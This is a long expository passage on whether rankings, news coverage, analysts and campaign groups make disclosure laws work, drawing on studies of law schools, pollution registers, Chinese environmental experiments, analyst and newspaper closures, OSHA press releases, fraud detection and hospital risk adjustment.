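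The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder argue that a rater can be independent and careful and still do damage. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), they interviewed deans, staff and faculty at American law schools about the yearly ranking in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. They call it reactivity when people change their behavior because someone is measuring them.

They describe two mechanisms, one of which is the self-fulfilling prophecy. The ranking relied heavily on surveys in which academics, lawyers and judges scored schools, though few of them knew most of the schools well. Some fell back on what they remembered of earlier rankings, so last year's position helped determine this year's. Good applicants also went to the higher-ranked school, which then had better students to report, so a gap that began as little more than noise could become real.

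The other mechanism, commensuration, turns different qualities into quantities on one scale. The difference between a school that trained lawyers for poor neighbourhoods and one that trained corporate lawyers became a number of places in the ranking, and whatever the formula left out became harder to defend in a budget meeting.

Espeland and Sauder found that schools moved money towards whatever counted in the ranking. They used scholarships to attract applicants with high entrance-test scores, often at the expense of those who needed the money, and spent heavily on brochures for people who might fill in the survey. Some schools gamed the ranking by admitting students with low scores to part-time programmes, where their scores didn't count, or by giving unemployed graduates temporary jobs to report them as employed. Many deans thought the ranking a poor measure of education but felt unable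 to ignore it because it mattered to their applicants, alumni and university presidents.

Defenders of disclosure can answer that they want organisations to remake themselves, provided the measure is a good one. If a hospital reorganises its wards around a published infection rate and fewer patients catch infections, reactivity has served the law's purpose. But a measure may stop being good once people start aiming at it. Test scores may have been a useful guide to a law school before schools began using scholarships to attract high scorers. Espeland and Sauder's findings show that a strong response to a ranking is poor evidence that it is working, though they don't show that every ranking deteriorates in this way.

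### Questions that divide the four views

Five questions separate the defenders, the opponents of mandates, those who think disclosure acts directly, and the critics of intermediaries.

- Does translation add anything to the raw data? If it does, companies that appear in a ranking or a news story should change more than similar companies that filed the same kind of figures and escaped notice. If measurement and comparison do the work, the two groups should look alike.

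- Whose reaction matters? A survey showing that patients ignore hospital scores is damaging if patients are supposed to switch hospitals. It matters much less if surgeons, insurers or regulators are the ones responding. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a response to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, adds the courts, arguing that certified company accounts help private lawsuits and government enforcement against fraud.

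- Does payment corrupt? Coffee's account suggests that it depends on what else the client can buy and on the threat of being sued, so changing who pays could help. Partnoy's suggests that it might not. A fund that may hold only highly graded bonds also benefits from lenient grades, so it could be as bad a paymaster as the company.

- Do companies improve or game? A better score fits either answer. To tell them apart, someone has to check an outcome that the score leaves out, such as what happened to the patients a hospital turned away.

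- Do raters measure the same thing? Sharkey, Hsu and Kovács (2022), in *Expert Critics, Rankings, and Review Aggregators*, describe a shift from markets dominated by expert critics to markets where critics, media rankings and online reviews operate side by side. Disagreement among them weakens the pressure on a company, as it does when campaign groups disagree about a factory, but agreement has a cost too. Sauder and Espeland argued in an earlier article, *Strength in Numbers?* (2006), that business schools had more freedom than law schools because they faced several rankings that used different formulas. A single dominant score puts the most pressure on a company to improve, and also gives it the most to gain from gaming.

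## Does turning pollution data into rankings and news cut pollution?

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A plant must file if it has at least ten employees, belongs to a listed industry and makes, processes or uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year. It reports how many pounds of each chemical it released into the air, water and land or sent elsewhere for disposal. The first filings covered 1987 and became public in June 1989. At first only manufacturers had to file, but the EPA extended the requirement in 1998 to several other heavily polluting industries, whose figures became public in 2000 (Moulton, Sanders and Wentland).

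The EPA reports that releases fell by about 43% in the first eleven years. Some of the reported reductions may not be real, since *Firm Operations, Biodiversity Loss, and Corporate Disclosure* (Dey, 2025) concludes that companies near ecologically sensitive areas underreport their impact.

Even a real fall of that size would be poor evidence that rankings and news stories cut pollution, because much else changed at the same time. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require controls on 189 toxic air pollutants. Many managers had also just seen their own pollution totals for the first time. To find out what interpretation adds, researchers need to compare plants that file the same kind of figures but differ in whether anyone interprets them.

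### What reporters and investors noticed in 1989

The first release of the data was a surprise, so researchers can use it to study who was paying attention. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that newspaper and magazine journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures for air emissions or waste shipped offsite. So reporters were picking out heavy polluters, at least as measured in pounds.

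Hamilton also looked at share prices, using an event study. The researcher estimates how a share would have moved on the day of the news given the rest of the market, and treats the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as the effect of the news. If a share that usually tracks the market rises by 0.7% on a day when the market rises by 1%, its "abnormal return" is −0.3%. Companies in the register had negative abnormal returns on the day the EPA released the figures and lost an average of $4.1 million in market value.

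That was a small sum for a large chemical company, but it suggests that investors learned something. We can't tell whether they learned it from the filings or from an intermediary, because the NRDC published its ranking the same day.

Later studies cast doubt on the share price evidence. Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, studied oil refineries and found that losses around the release dates were no longer statistically significant once she corrected the method. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) reported that investors' reactions differed across three highly polluting industries. However, the economists Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen reported in 1997 that the companies whose shares had fallen most on the news later cut their emissions by more than their competitors did, though those companies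 may also have had the most left to cut.

### States that explained the figures

The duty to file is federal, so plants in every state fill in the same form, but states differ in what they do with the data. Some have simply republished the figures, while others have analysed them and explained the results to residents. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2009), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, used this difference to ask whether processing the data achieves more than just releasing it. They started from the premise that the register measures pollution in pounds, whereas the public cares about health risks.

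One study of American states found that state efforts to process pollution data were associated with lower health risks from toxic emissions, and that releasing raw data did little by itself. It is the most direct American study of the question because companies had disclosed the same things whether or not their state processed the data.

States weren't assigned to these policies at random, though. A state that pays staff to analyse pollution data probably also inspects more factories and has voters who care more about pollution. Bae and colleagues studied analyses published by governments, which can back them up with inspections, so a campaign group that published the same analysis might get less of a response.

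A separate study by Doshi, Dowell and Toffel helps explain why raw totals might fail. They examined how thousands of plants responded when the EPA expanded the list of chemicals that plants had to report, which exposed emissions that outsiders had never seen. Large companies cut their overall emissions but did not significantly cut the particularly harmful ones, as one would expect if managers were trying to lower a published total in pounds.

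In the same study, plants owned by private companies improved faster than those owned by listed ones, and also cut their particularly harmful emissions more aggressively. This is evidence against the stock market being the main source of pressure, because private companies have no traded shares for disappointed investors to sell. Plants close to their headquarters also did better, and Doshi and colleagues found that smaller plants improved faster than large ones. Perhaps owners who live near a plant care more about what their neighbours think.

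### Plants with newspapers nearby

In 2003 two Chevron oil refineries each reported about a million pounds of toxic emissions. The one in Contra Costa County, California, had several newspapers nearby, and within two days of the data's publication local papers ran five articles naming it a top polluter. The one in Jackson County, Mississippi, had a single newspaper within 20 miles, and the press didn't mention its toxic emissions between 2003 and 2008. By 2009 emissions had fallen by 50% at the California refinery and 7% at the Mississippi one. The economist Pamela Campa opens *Press and Leaks* (2012) with this pair, then asks whether the pattern holds more widely, since California might have been stricter with its refinery anyway.

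She compared about 16,000 plants from 1998 to 2009 with others in the same industry group, county and year. She measured a plant's exposure by adding up the newspapers within 20 miles, weighting each by one divided by its distance in miles. A plant with one newspaper five miles away scores 0.2, and a plant with three at that distance scores 0.6. The plant with three was 0.4 percentage points more likely to be covered than the plant with one, a difference equal to about 16% of the average chance of coverage.

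Plants with more exposure also polluted less. Campa estimates that going from the 5th to the 95th percentile of exposure would lower a plant's emissions by 15%. She found no sign that companies with several plants were shifting emissions to places with fewer newspapers.

The version Campa published in 2018 has somewhat different numbers. Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment*, based on an interview with her, reports that a plant eight kilometres from four newspapers emitted 9% less than one eight kilometres from a single paper. Only 4% of the top 20 polluters in each state had received any coverage of their figures. In her earlier draft, Campa theorises that such rare coverage could matter because companies respond to the threat of a story. The plants most likely to be covered would therefore clean up first and never appear in the paper. Comparing plants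 by location can detect these early cuts.

Campa also followed plants that made the news. Emissions from covered plants in consumer goods industries fell by 29% relative to plants without coverage, and the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. One example in Pacific Standard is less convincing than this average. In 2002 a Massachusetts newspaper named the Somerset power plant as the state's third-biggest emitter, and figures the plant submitted later that year showed a drop of around 60%. But plants report each summer on the previous calendar year, so if those dates are right, the drop happened in 2001, before the story ran.

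Towns with several newspapers may also have more educated and politically active residents, and this, rather than the newspapers, might be the reason plants there report lower emissions. Campa checked this by counting universities instead, because they cluster in the same sort of place. Plants near more universities didn't report lower emissions. That makes the explanation less likely, though it can't rule out every difference between towns.

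Nearby newspapers had an effect only in industries that make consumer goods, a group that includes oil and gas. Campa thinks this is because companies fear losing customers. House buyers seem not to have reacted to the register, since earlier work she cites found that it had no effect on house prices, even where many people read newspapers. The press can still influence companies without retail customers, as it did with Sheldahl. Such cases may be too rare to show up in an average, and they depend on a local paper, which fewer towns now have.

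### Scorecard and the environmental raters

Scorecard covered every plant in the country, whereas a newspaper might cover a few. It let users search by postcode and send ready-made faxes. To compare cancer-causing chemicals, the site converted each into the amount of benzene that would pose the same risk, so 50 pounds of a chemical ten times as potent as benzene counted as 500 pounds of benzene.

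Nobody seems to have produced a convincing estimate of how much pollution Scorecard prevented. It covered all the plants from the day it opened, so there was no comparison group, and reported releases had already been falling for a decade. The trade-magazine advice to managers to look up their own plants shows that companies were paying attention, but not that they cut emissions. The site's figures later fell years out of date, so any pressure it exerted probably faded.

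Researchers have got clearer evidence from ratings that began at different times for different companies. KLD Research & Analytics graded companies' environmental records, partly using data from the register, for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. In the early 2000s it expanded its coverage, so hundreds of companies received their first grades for reasons that had little to do with their own conduct. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, found that companies with poor grades later improved their environmental performance more than the others did. The improvement came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and those that could improve cheaply.

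A company with a bad record has more room to improve and might have moved towards the average even without a grade. But many of these companies had been filing emissions figures for more than a decade before KLD graded them, so filing alone hadn't led them to make all the cheap improvements.

Good ratings may have the opposite effect. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings in the early 1990s, which found that companies with favourable ratings later did worse. If both findings hold, ratings push bad performers to improve but let good ones relax, and the overall effect on pollution could be small. The effect also depends on who rates the company, since raters often disagree.

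Comparing rated with unrated companies will also miss part of the effect if the unrated ones react to their peers' ratings. According to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, Sharkey and Bromley saw such reactions when they followed companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and others that stayed unrated.

### China's pollution maps and the cities they grade

American researchers mostly had to rely on differences that arose by accident. In China, several teams have worked with campaign groups to assign publicity at random, which gives much stronger evidence of cause and effect.

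Ma Jun, a former investigative reporter, founded the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs (IPE) in 2006. Chinese agencies were publishing water readings and notices of violations, but on scattered websites and in different formats. IPE gathered them into a database and mapped them, so anyone could look up a city or a factory by name.

Corporate buyers became one of the main audiences for IPE's database. A clothing or electronics brand can check its suppliers against the database, and IPE presses brands to do so. A supplier with a recorded violation then has to explain it and show that the problem is fixed, or risk losing the order. In 2011 IPE and other groups accused Apple of ignoring pollution at its suppliers, and the following year Apple agreed to outside audits of some of their plants. In Northfield, Sheldahl's industrial customers might have put pressure on it in the same way.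 Most of the evidence that this pressure works in China comes from individual cases.

IPE also grades city governments. Since 2008, national rules have required cities to publish information on polluters, including violations and the handling of complaints. Many cities have been slow to comply. IPE's Pollution Information Transparency Index, developed with the NRDC, scores cities from 0 to 100. A city that does everything the law requires gets 60 and can earn the other 40 points by making the information timely and easy to use.

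Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019), in *Non‐Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, tested the index by scoring 50 cities it had not previously covered, then publishing the scores of 25 chosen at random and keeping the rest secret. In the first year, the average score rose from 39.9 to 48.8 in the cities with published scores and from 39.8 to 41.5 in the others. A year later the gap was still about 7 points, but it just missed the 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

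The researchers looked at social media posts and citizens' petitions, interviewed officials in 20 of the cities, and found little sign that residents had reacted to the index. They think it worked instead by making it easier for the central government to check on local officials, whose promotions depend on the central government.

Their model of this is a game in which the city decides whether to comply and the central government decides whether to check. If cities always complied, checking would be a waste of money, and if nobody ever checked, cities would never comply. Both sides therefore end up mixing their choices. The central government is willing to check only some of the time when the cost of a check exactly equals the chance of finding a violation multiplied by what it gains from punishing one. The chance that a city breaks the rules is therefore

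cost of a check ÷ gain from punishing a violation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check costs the government 2 and punishing a violation gains it 5 by heading off public anger. Cities would then break the rules 40% of the time. If a published index cut the cost of a check to 1, that would fall to 20%. Such a saving is plausible because the research team needed about one person-week to score each city.

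The experiment measured how much cities disclosed, not how much their factories emitted. Anderson and colleagues also chose cities they expected to respond well, so the effect elsewhere is probably smaller. *Informal regulation by nongovernmental organizations enhances corporate compliance* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports another nationwide trial, which randomly assigned a campaign group's monitoring among heavily polluting companies on the Chinese stock market. It also found that environmental disclosure improved, but again measured disclosure rather than emissions.

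### Complaints about figures anyone could see

The strongest evidence concerns pollution itself. China requires its major polluters to run automatic meters that send hourly emissions figures to regulators, and provincial websites publish the figures in real time alongside the legal limits. In 2020 the system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Anyone could see which plants were exceeding the limits, yet more than a third of them had done so at some point in 2019.

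In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) randomly divided all of these plants into three groups for an experiment that ran from May to December 2020. When a plant in the first group broke a limit, volunteers posted a complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local environmental agency. When a plant in the second group broke a limit, they complained privately to either the agency or the company. They made no complaints about plants in the third group.

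The complaints contained no facts that the agency didn't already have, and the public and private versions used much the same words. On any given day, 0.936% of plants in the third group were breaking a limit. Private complaints lowered the rate by about 24%, and public ones by about 62%. Public complaints also reduced average concentrations of sulphur dioxide in plants' emissions by 12.2% and of a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7%. The effect of private complaints on these concentrations was too small to distinguish from chance.

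To see why publicity helped, the researchers paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise averaged fewer than one. Agencies were 40% more likely to reply to the promoted posts and nearly 65% more likely to investigate on site. Officials had told the team that local politicians discouraged them from troubling important employers, but that a protest could end their careers. They presumably thought a post that was attracting attention was more likely to lead to a protest.

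Customers don't appear to have been the audience. Buntaine and colleagues found no consistent difference between makers of finished goods, which have a public image to protect, and other companies. Campa did find a difference in America. The simplest explanation is that newspaper articles reach shoppers, while posts that tag a regulator are aimed at the regulator.

Someone also had to check the figures before complaining. The raw data contained 12,596 apparent violations, but environmental science students judged only 5,366 to be real. Many of the rest came from meters that kept running after production had stopped. An automatic system that complained about every reading over the limit would have been wrong more than half the time, and agencies might soon have started to ignore it.

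Complaints could lead an agency with few inspectors to neglect the plants nobody complains about. To test this, the researchers assigned 95% of plants in some cities and 70% in others to the complaint treatment. Plants without complaints did no worse in the cities where complaints were more common. Sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was also 3.5% lower in those cities, although that estimate is less certain than the others.

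The main effect was probably as large as it was partly because complying was cheap. When the researchers joined some inspections, they saw that almost all the large plants already owned the equipment they needed and had been switching it off to save energy. A company that had to redesign its process to comply would have much more reason to put up with the complaints.

### What a portal can do without a free press or strong courts

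Chinese campaign groups can't count on the kind of press, union and permit process that helped the residents of Northfield. Anderson and colleagues note that national rules make it illegal for groups to openly press officials to change policy. But a portal can still help the central government supervise local officials. The central government wants its pollution rules obeyed but can't easily see whether local officials are enforcing them, so an outsider who can see this is useful to it.

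Sharing pollution data can work without much publicity. *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality*, from the 2035 Initiative, summarises a separate experiment on polluted urban rivers, in which campaign groups helped to clean up the water by sharing their monitoring results with local governments. The press may also help, even under censorship. CERDI (2025), a French development research centre, describes a study in which Chinese towns had less pollution when environmental news was more negative in tone. This is only a correlation, and the negative coverage could reflect a clean-up campaign that the authorities had already begun.

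The arrangement depends on official tolerance. In a summary of their work, Anderson and colleagues say that campaign groups can play this role as long as they don't increase public discontent. But in the Weibo experiment, complaints worked best when they hinted at discontent. So a group has to make local officials nervous without alarming the government above them. It can do little about pollution that the central government has decided to allow, and it would lose the data it relies on if the state stopped publishing it.

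### Which of the four views fits best

On balance, these results support the defenders of disclosure, who expect raw data to have more effect when intermediaries translate it. The main evidence is the Weibo experiment, in which all the plants' figures were already public, but plants broke the limits far less often when somebody complained about them publicly. The studies of American states and newspapers are weaker but also support this view.

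This evidence gives opponents of mandates little support, because the intermediaries relied on figures that only a government could have compelled companies to disclose. Critics who think intermediaries do harm can point to the companies that made less effort after receiving good grades. The large companies that cut their total pollution but not their most toxic chemicals offer these critics weaker support, because a ranking weighted by toxicity would have discouraged that.

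Karkkainen's view that disclosure acts directly on companies has more support than the experiments might suggest. Campa's draft estimates that if no American plant had been near a newspaper, total toxic emissions would have been only 3% higher, and those from makers of final goods 11% higher. That 3% is small beside the 43% drop in the register's first eleven years, much of which may well have come from ordinary regulation and from managers seeing their own figures. However, newspapers are only one kind of intermediary, and Campa's data begin after the steepest falls in emissions.

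## What happens to companies when analysts and local newspapers disappear?

Most of the pollution studies measured what happens when somebody starts rating, reporting on or complaining about a company. Researchers can also study what happens when an analyst or newspaper disappears for reasons unrelated to the companies it covered. Those companies must still file the same documents, so their conduct should hardly change if disclosure influences managers directly, as Karkkainen argued. If their conduct gets worse than that of similar companies that kept their coverage, the lost coverage is the most likely cause.

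### How few people open an annual report

American listed companies file their annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, which posts them at once on a free website called EDGAR. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) counts investors' requests for these reports in the site's logs from 2003 to 2012. The average company's report received a total of 28.4 requests on the day of filing and the day after. The median company's report received nine on the first day, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018).

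These counts are rough because researchers have to separate people from software that downloads filings in bulk. After robots and irrelevant entries are filtered out, the University of Notre Dame's cleaned version of the logs keeps only about 220 million of more than 15 billion records. *Using the EDGAR Log File Data Set* (Ryans, 2017) compared three ways of spotting robots. The methods classified 96% of users the same way, but their counts of requests for a sample of annual reports differed by up to 27%. The logs also miss anyone who reads a report on Bloomberg or the company's own website (Li and Sun, *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*). The real audience is therefore larger, but probably still a tiny fraction of a typical company's shareholders. Under Gilson and Kraakman's theory, however, a handful of professional readers is enough, so a better test is whether anything changes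 when one of them leaves.

### Companies that lost an analyst

Analysts prefer to cover well-run companies, so comparing companies that have many analysts with companies that have few would be misleading. Chen, Harford and Lin (2015), in *Do Analysts Matter for Governance?*, avoided this problem by studying 46 closures and mergers of brokerage firms, which employ many of the analysts who publish research on companies. A broker usually closes because of its own business strategy. When two brokers merge and each has an analyst covering the same oil company, the merged firm needs only one of them. The researchers included a company affected by a merger only if the surviving broker kept covering it, to exclude companies dropped for being badly run.

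The typical company lost one analyst out of about twelve. Chen and colleagues measured how its conduct changed between the year before and the year after, then subtracted the change at similar companies that hadn't lost an analyst. On this measure, chief executives' total pay rose by about 10.8%. Companies also made worse acquisitions. The buyer's share price did 1.3 percentage points worse in the five days around the announcement and was about 9 percentage points more likely to fall relative to the market. Investors valued each extra dollar of cash the company held about 33 cents less than before, apparently because they expected managers to waste more of it.

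Managers also managed earnings more, using accounting judgements or steps such as cutting research spending to make profits look better or smoother. One standard measure of earnings management rose by 0.036, compared with an average of 0.192. Chen and colleagues didn't use matched companies for this test, so it is weaker than their tests of pay and acquisitions. But Irani and Oesch (2013), in *Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure*, also found that financial reporting got worse when brokerage mergers reduced analyst coverage.

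Boards may have had a legitimate reason to raise pay. Chief executives received more new share options after the analyst left, and Chen and colleagues accept that boards may have used these to replace outside scrutiny with a financial incentive. The poor acquisitions are harder to explain this way.

Most of the harm occurred at companies that started with few analysts, about five on average. Companies with many analysts showed no significant change. The effects were also larger when the lost analyst had been more critical than average or had worked for an independent research firm, which fits the complaint that analysts at investment banks often acted as salesmen. By the third year most companies had regained their coverage, and the researchers no longer found significant effects. This makes it more believable that losing the analyst caused the harm, and suggests that the market replaces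 a lost analyst fairly quickly when someone can make money from the coverage.

Companies that lose an analyst also change in ways that have little to do with misconduct. *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks*, by Derrien and Kecskés, found that these companies cut their investment by 1.9% of total assets relative to similar companies. Derrien and Kecskés had expected this because investors who know less about a company charge it more for capital. Losing an analyst can also affect employees, because analysts put pressure on companies to serve their own clients, who are investors. *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?*, by Abdulsalam, found that companies treated their employees significantly better after brokerage mergers reduced coverage. An intermediary that protects shareholders from an overpaid chief executive may also push the company to spend less on its staff.

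### Fewer analysts, rosier forecasts

Losing an analyst also affects the analysts who remain. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, studied fifteen brokerage mergers between 1980 and 2005 to test whether forecasts become more optimistic when fewer analysts compete. They defined bias as forecast earnings per share minus actual earnings per share, divided by the previous year's share price. If that price was $50, a forecast of $3.00 and actual earnings of $1.65 give a bias of 2.7%, which was about average for the companies in the study.

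Losing one analyst raised the average bias by 0.13 percentage points, or about 6 cents on a $50 share. The bias rose by 0.78 points, or 39 cents, at companies with five or fewer analysts, and barely changed at companies with more than twenty. Analysts at brokers that weren't involved in the merger also became more optimistic, so the merged firms firing their pessimistic analysts can't explain the result alone.

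One reason, according to economic theory, is that a company must spend more to silence more analysts. Suppose that being the only analyst to report some bad news is worth $1 million to that analyst's career. The company then has to offer each analyst favours worth that much, such as investment banking work for the analyst's employer, because anyone who breaks ranks while the others stay silent gets the whole reward. Silencing five analysts therefore costs $5 million, and silencing twenty costs $20 million. A larger group is also more likely to include an analyst whom no favour would keep quiet.

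Hong and Kacperczyk give the example of Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst at the brokerage Oppenheimer. In October 2007 Whitney warned that Citibank might go bankrupt because of its subprime mortgages, and other analysts then reported the same bad news. The example also shows that having many analysts does not guarantee that bad news is reported, since more than twenty covered Citibank and the others had kept quiet until Whitney spoke up.

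### Towns that lost their newspaper

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, did a similar test with 33 closures of American daily newspapers. They counted the federal penalties, more than half of them for workplace safety, received by the local plants, shops and offices of listed companies. They compared these facilities with ones in places that hadn't lost a newspaper, including other facilities of the same companies. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

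Both percentages are easy to misread. Most facilities have no violations in a given year, so Heese and colleagues added one to every count and every dollar total before taking logarithms. A facility that goes from no violations to one then moves up by ln 2, or about 0.69. An average rise of 0.011 is what we would see if 1.6 more facilities in every hundred had a violation each year, since 0.016 × 0.69 ≈ 0.011. If each of them paid a penalty of $15,000, which was about the median, the penalty measure would rise by

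0.016 × ln(15,001) ≈ 0.15.

So a few more ordinary fines could produce both results. Heese and colleagues suggest that violations also became more serious, but the figures can be explained without that. The increase in the number of violations is larger than the 1.1% figure suggests, though. The average was about 16 violations a year per hundred facilities, so 1.6 more would be an increase of about 10%.

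A declining town might lose its newspaper at the same time as its struggling factories start to cut corners, so Heese and colleagues tested whether local decline could explain the rise in violations. Conduct at the affected facilities hadn't been getting worse before the newspapers closed. The effect was concentrated at large, newsworthy companies, although smaller ones in the same towns faced the same local economy. It was also stronger where the closed paper had few or no local rivals. Violations also rose after closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers but is unlikely to have affected factory safety in any other way.

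The data include only the violations that agencies caught. Workplace safety inspections did not change significantly after a newspaper closed, so extra inspections probably don't explain the increase in recorded violations. If newspapers had been tipping off the agencies, the true increase would be larger than the recorded one. Toxic releases also rose by about 18% at the facilities that had to report them, which is consistent with Campa's finding that plants near newspapers pollute less.

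There were good reasons to expect local newspaper closures to have no effect. The papers have few reporters and depend largely on advertising, and Heese and colleagues cite earlier research in which local papers slanted their coverage in favour of local companies. But some did serious investigative work. The *Rocky Mountain News* in Denver, which closed in 2009, exposed fraud at the telecoms company Qwest in 2003, a year before the SEC took action. A town that loses its paper can't count on a replacement the way a listed company that loses an analyst can, because investors can't make a trading profit from a story about a local factory.

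### When the government writes the story

A regulator can do some of a reporter's work. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a set amount, $40,000 in most regions. Some offices were already doing this. The releases went to local newspapers and trade magazines. When OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, the *Gainesville Times* ran the story the same day.

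*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used OSHA's penalty cutoff for press releases as a natural experiment. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. OSHA hadn't announced the cutoff, so employers had little chance to argue their penalties down to just below it. Johnson then looked at what happened at other workplaces nearby.

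In Johnson's 2017 draft, a press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Serious accidents also became less common. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Johnson conservatively estimated in the draft that OSHA would need at least 40 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The published article puts the number at 210, a revision large enough to suggest that both figures are approximate. Even the lower figure is impressive for a regulator that, together with its state counterparts, inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces a year.

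Johnson found improvements only in areas with strong unions, including at workplaces without a union. If employers had responded only because the news made them expect an inspection, they should have responded everywhere. Johnson concludes that they feared what their workers would do with the news, such as demanding safer conditions or higher pay. Areas with strong unions differ in other ways, so this isn't conclusive, but it matches what happened at Sheldahl, where the union used a newspaper ranking to win a contract.

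Even a thinly staffed newspaper can print a press release with almost no effort, but the release still needs an outlet to publish it. In its summary of the research, the American Economic Association warns that declines in unions and local news could each make the policy less effective. Social media might fill part of the gap.

### Who finds out about fraud

The filings in these studies contained facts that a careful reader could use. Fraud is harder to detect because the company tries to keep the important facts out of its filings. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to identify who first exposed it. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's leadership.

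| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Access to information | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Saw it at work | Sometimes a large reward, often their job |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | Mostly public information | Profit if the share price falls |
| Analysts | About 14% | Accounts and industry trends | No more promotions, but fewer demotions |
| Journalists | 13% | Public information and their own reporting | Better jobs |
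| Industry regulators | 13% | Legal power to demand records | Unknown |
| Auditors | 10.5% | The company's books | Often lost the client |
| The SEC | 7% | Legal power to investigate | Unknown |
| Shareholders | 3% | Mostly public information | Value of their shares |
| Law firms | 3% | Mostly public information | Fees |

The SEC and auditors, who are supposed to protect investors from false accounts, together exposed fewer than one in five frauds. Auditors had good reason to keep quiet, since half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those who didn't expose fraud at their client. But Dyck and colleagues also found that the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. This supports Coffee's argument that gatekeepers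 respond to what the law demands.

Journalists mattered more in the biggest cases. Giving more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements raised the press's share to 24%. Exposing a fraud like Enron's does far more for a reporter's career than exposing a minor irregularity at a little-known company.

Employees learn about fraud in the course of their ordinary work, but reporting it can badly damage their careers. Of the employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards encouraged employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. The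 successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

These findings suggest that published documents aren't enough to expose fraud. Employees, industry regulators and auditors exposed about 40% of the frauds, and all of them had access to information that the public lacked. Analysts and short sellers exposed more than a quarter, so outsiders can sometimes tell that a company's figures are wrong. But a policy that only lengthens annual reports would do nothing to help an engineer or billing clerk who knows that the existing report is false. Protecting and paying such people may expose more fraud than requiring companies to disclose more. The study can't count undiscovered frauds, which presumably neither the filings nor the staff revealed.

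### Could software replace the lost readers?

AI models can now read an annual report in seconds and compare it with the previous year's. By Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, lowering the cost of analyzing reports should bring scrutiny to companies too small for a human analyst to cover profitably. Companies with few analysts also behaved worst after losing one, so the potential benefit is large.

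But the analysts did more than read. They also questioned managers on quarterly calls and published opinions under their own names. If a fund's software privately lowers its valuation of a company, the share price may fall, but the workers at a poultry plant learn nothing they can use. Software that reads only filings may detect numbers that contradict each other, but it can't learn what an employee saw. The advantage of having many analysts is that one of them may disagree with the rest. That advantage would weaken if most investors came to rely on the same few models, because those models could all miss the same warning.

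The data in the studies of lost analysts end in 2011, long before such tools existed, so they can't show how these effects balance out. Researchers could repeat the studies with more recent broker closures. If losing an analyst no longer changes chief executives' pay and acquisitions, software has probably taken over the analyst's job. If it still does, managers must have been responding to something about the analyst that software doesn't yet provide.

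## Hospital rankings: who reacts, and does care improve?

The effects of hospital scores are easier to trace than those of analyst coverage, because researchers can count the patients who switch hospitals, ask managers what they did about a bad score and check how patients fared. When a company behaves worse after an analyst stops covering it, it is hard to tell whose opinion its managers had been worrying about. Hospitals also have an unusually direct way of gaming a score, since they can lower their death rates by refusing the sickest patients.

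### Correcting for how ill patients were

A hospital that takes the most serious cases will lose more patients than one that takes mild cases, even if its doctors are better. Risk adjustment corrects death rates for how ill patients were on arrival. Analysts use records from every hospital in a state to estimate how likely a patient of a given age and condition is to die. They add up those chances for one hospital's patients to get the number who would die there if its care were average. Then they divide actual deaths by this expected number and multiply by the statewide death rate.

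Suppose that 3% of all patients in a state die after an operation, including 1% of low-risk patients and 8% of high-risk ones. Two hospitals each operate on 500 people:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 200 | 400 |
| High-risk patients | 300 | 100 |
| Actual deaths | 20 | 15 |
| Raw death rate | 4% | 3% |
| Expected deaths | 2 + 24 = 26 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 0.77 | 1.25 |
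| Risk-adjusted death rate | 2.3% | 3.75% |

Hospital B has the lower raw rate, but Hospital A is doing better with the patients it has.

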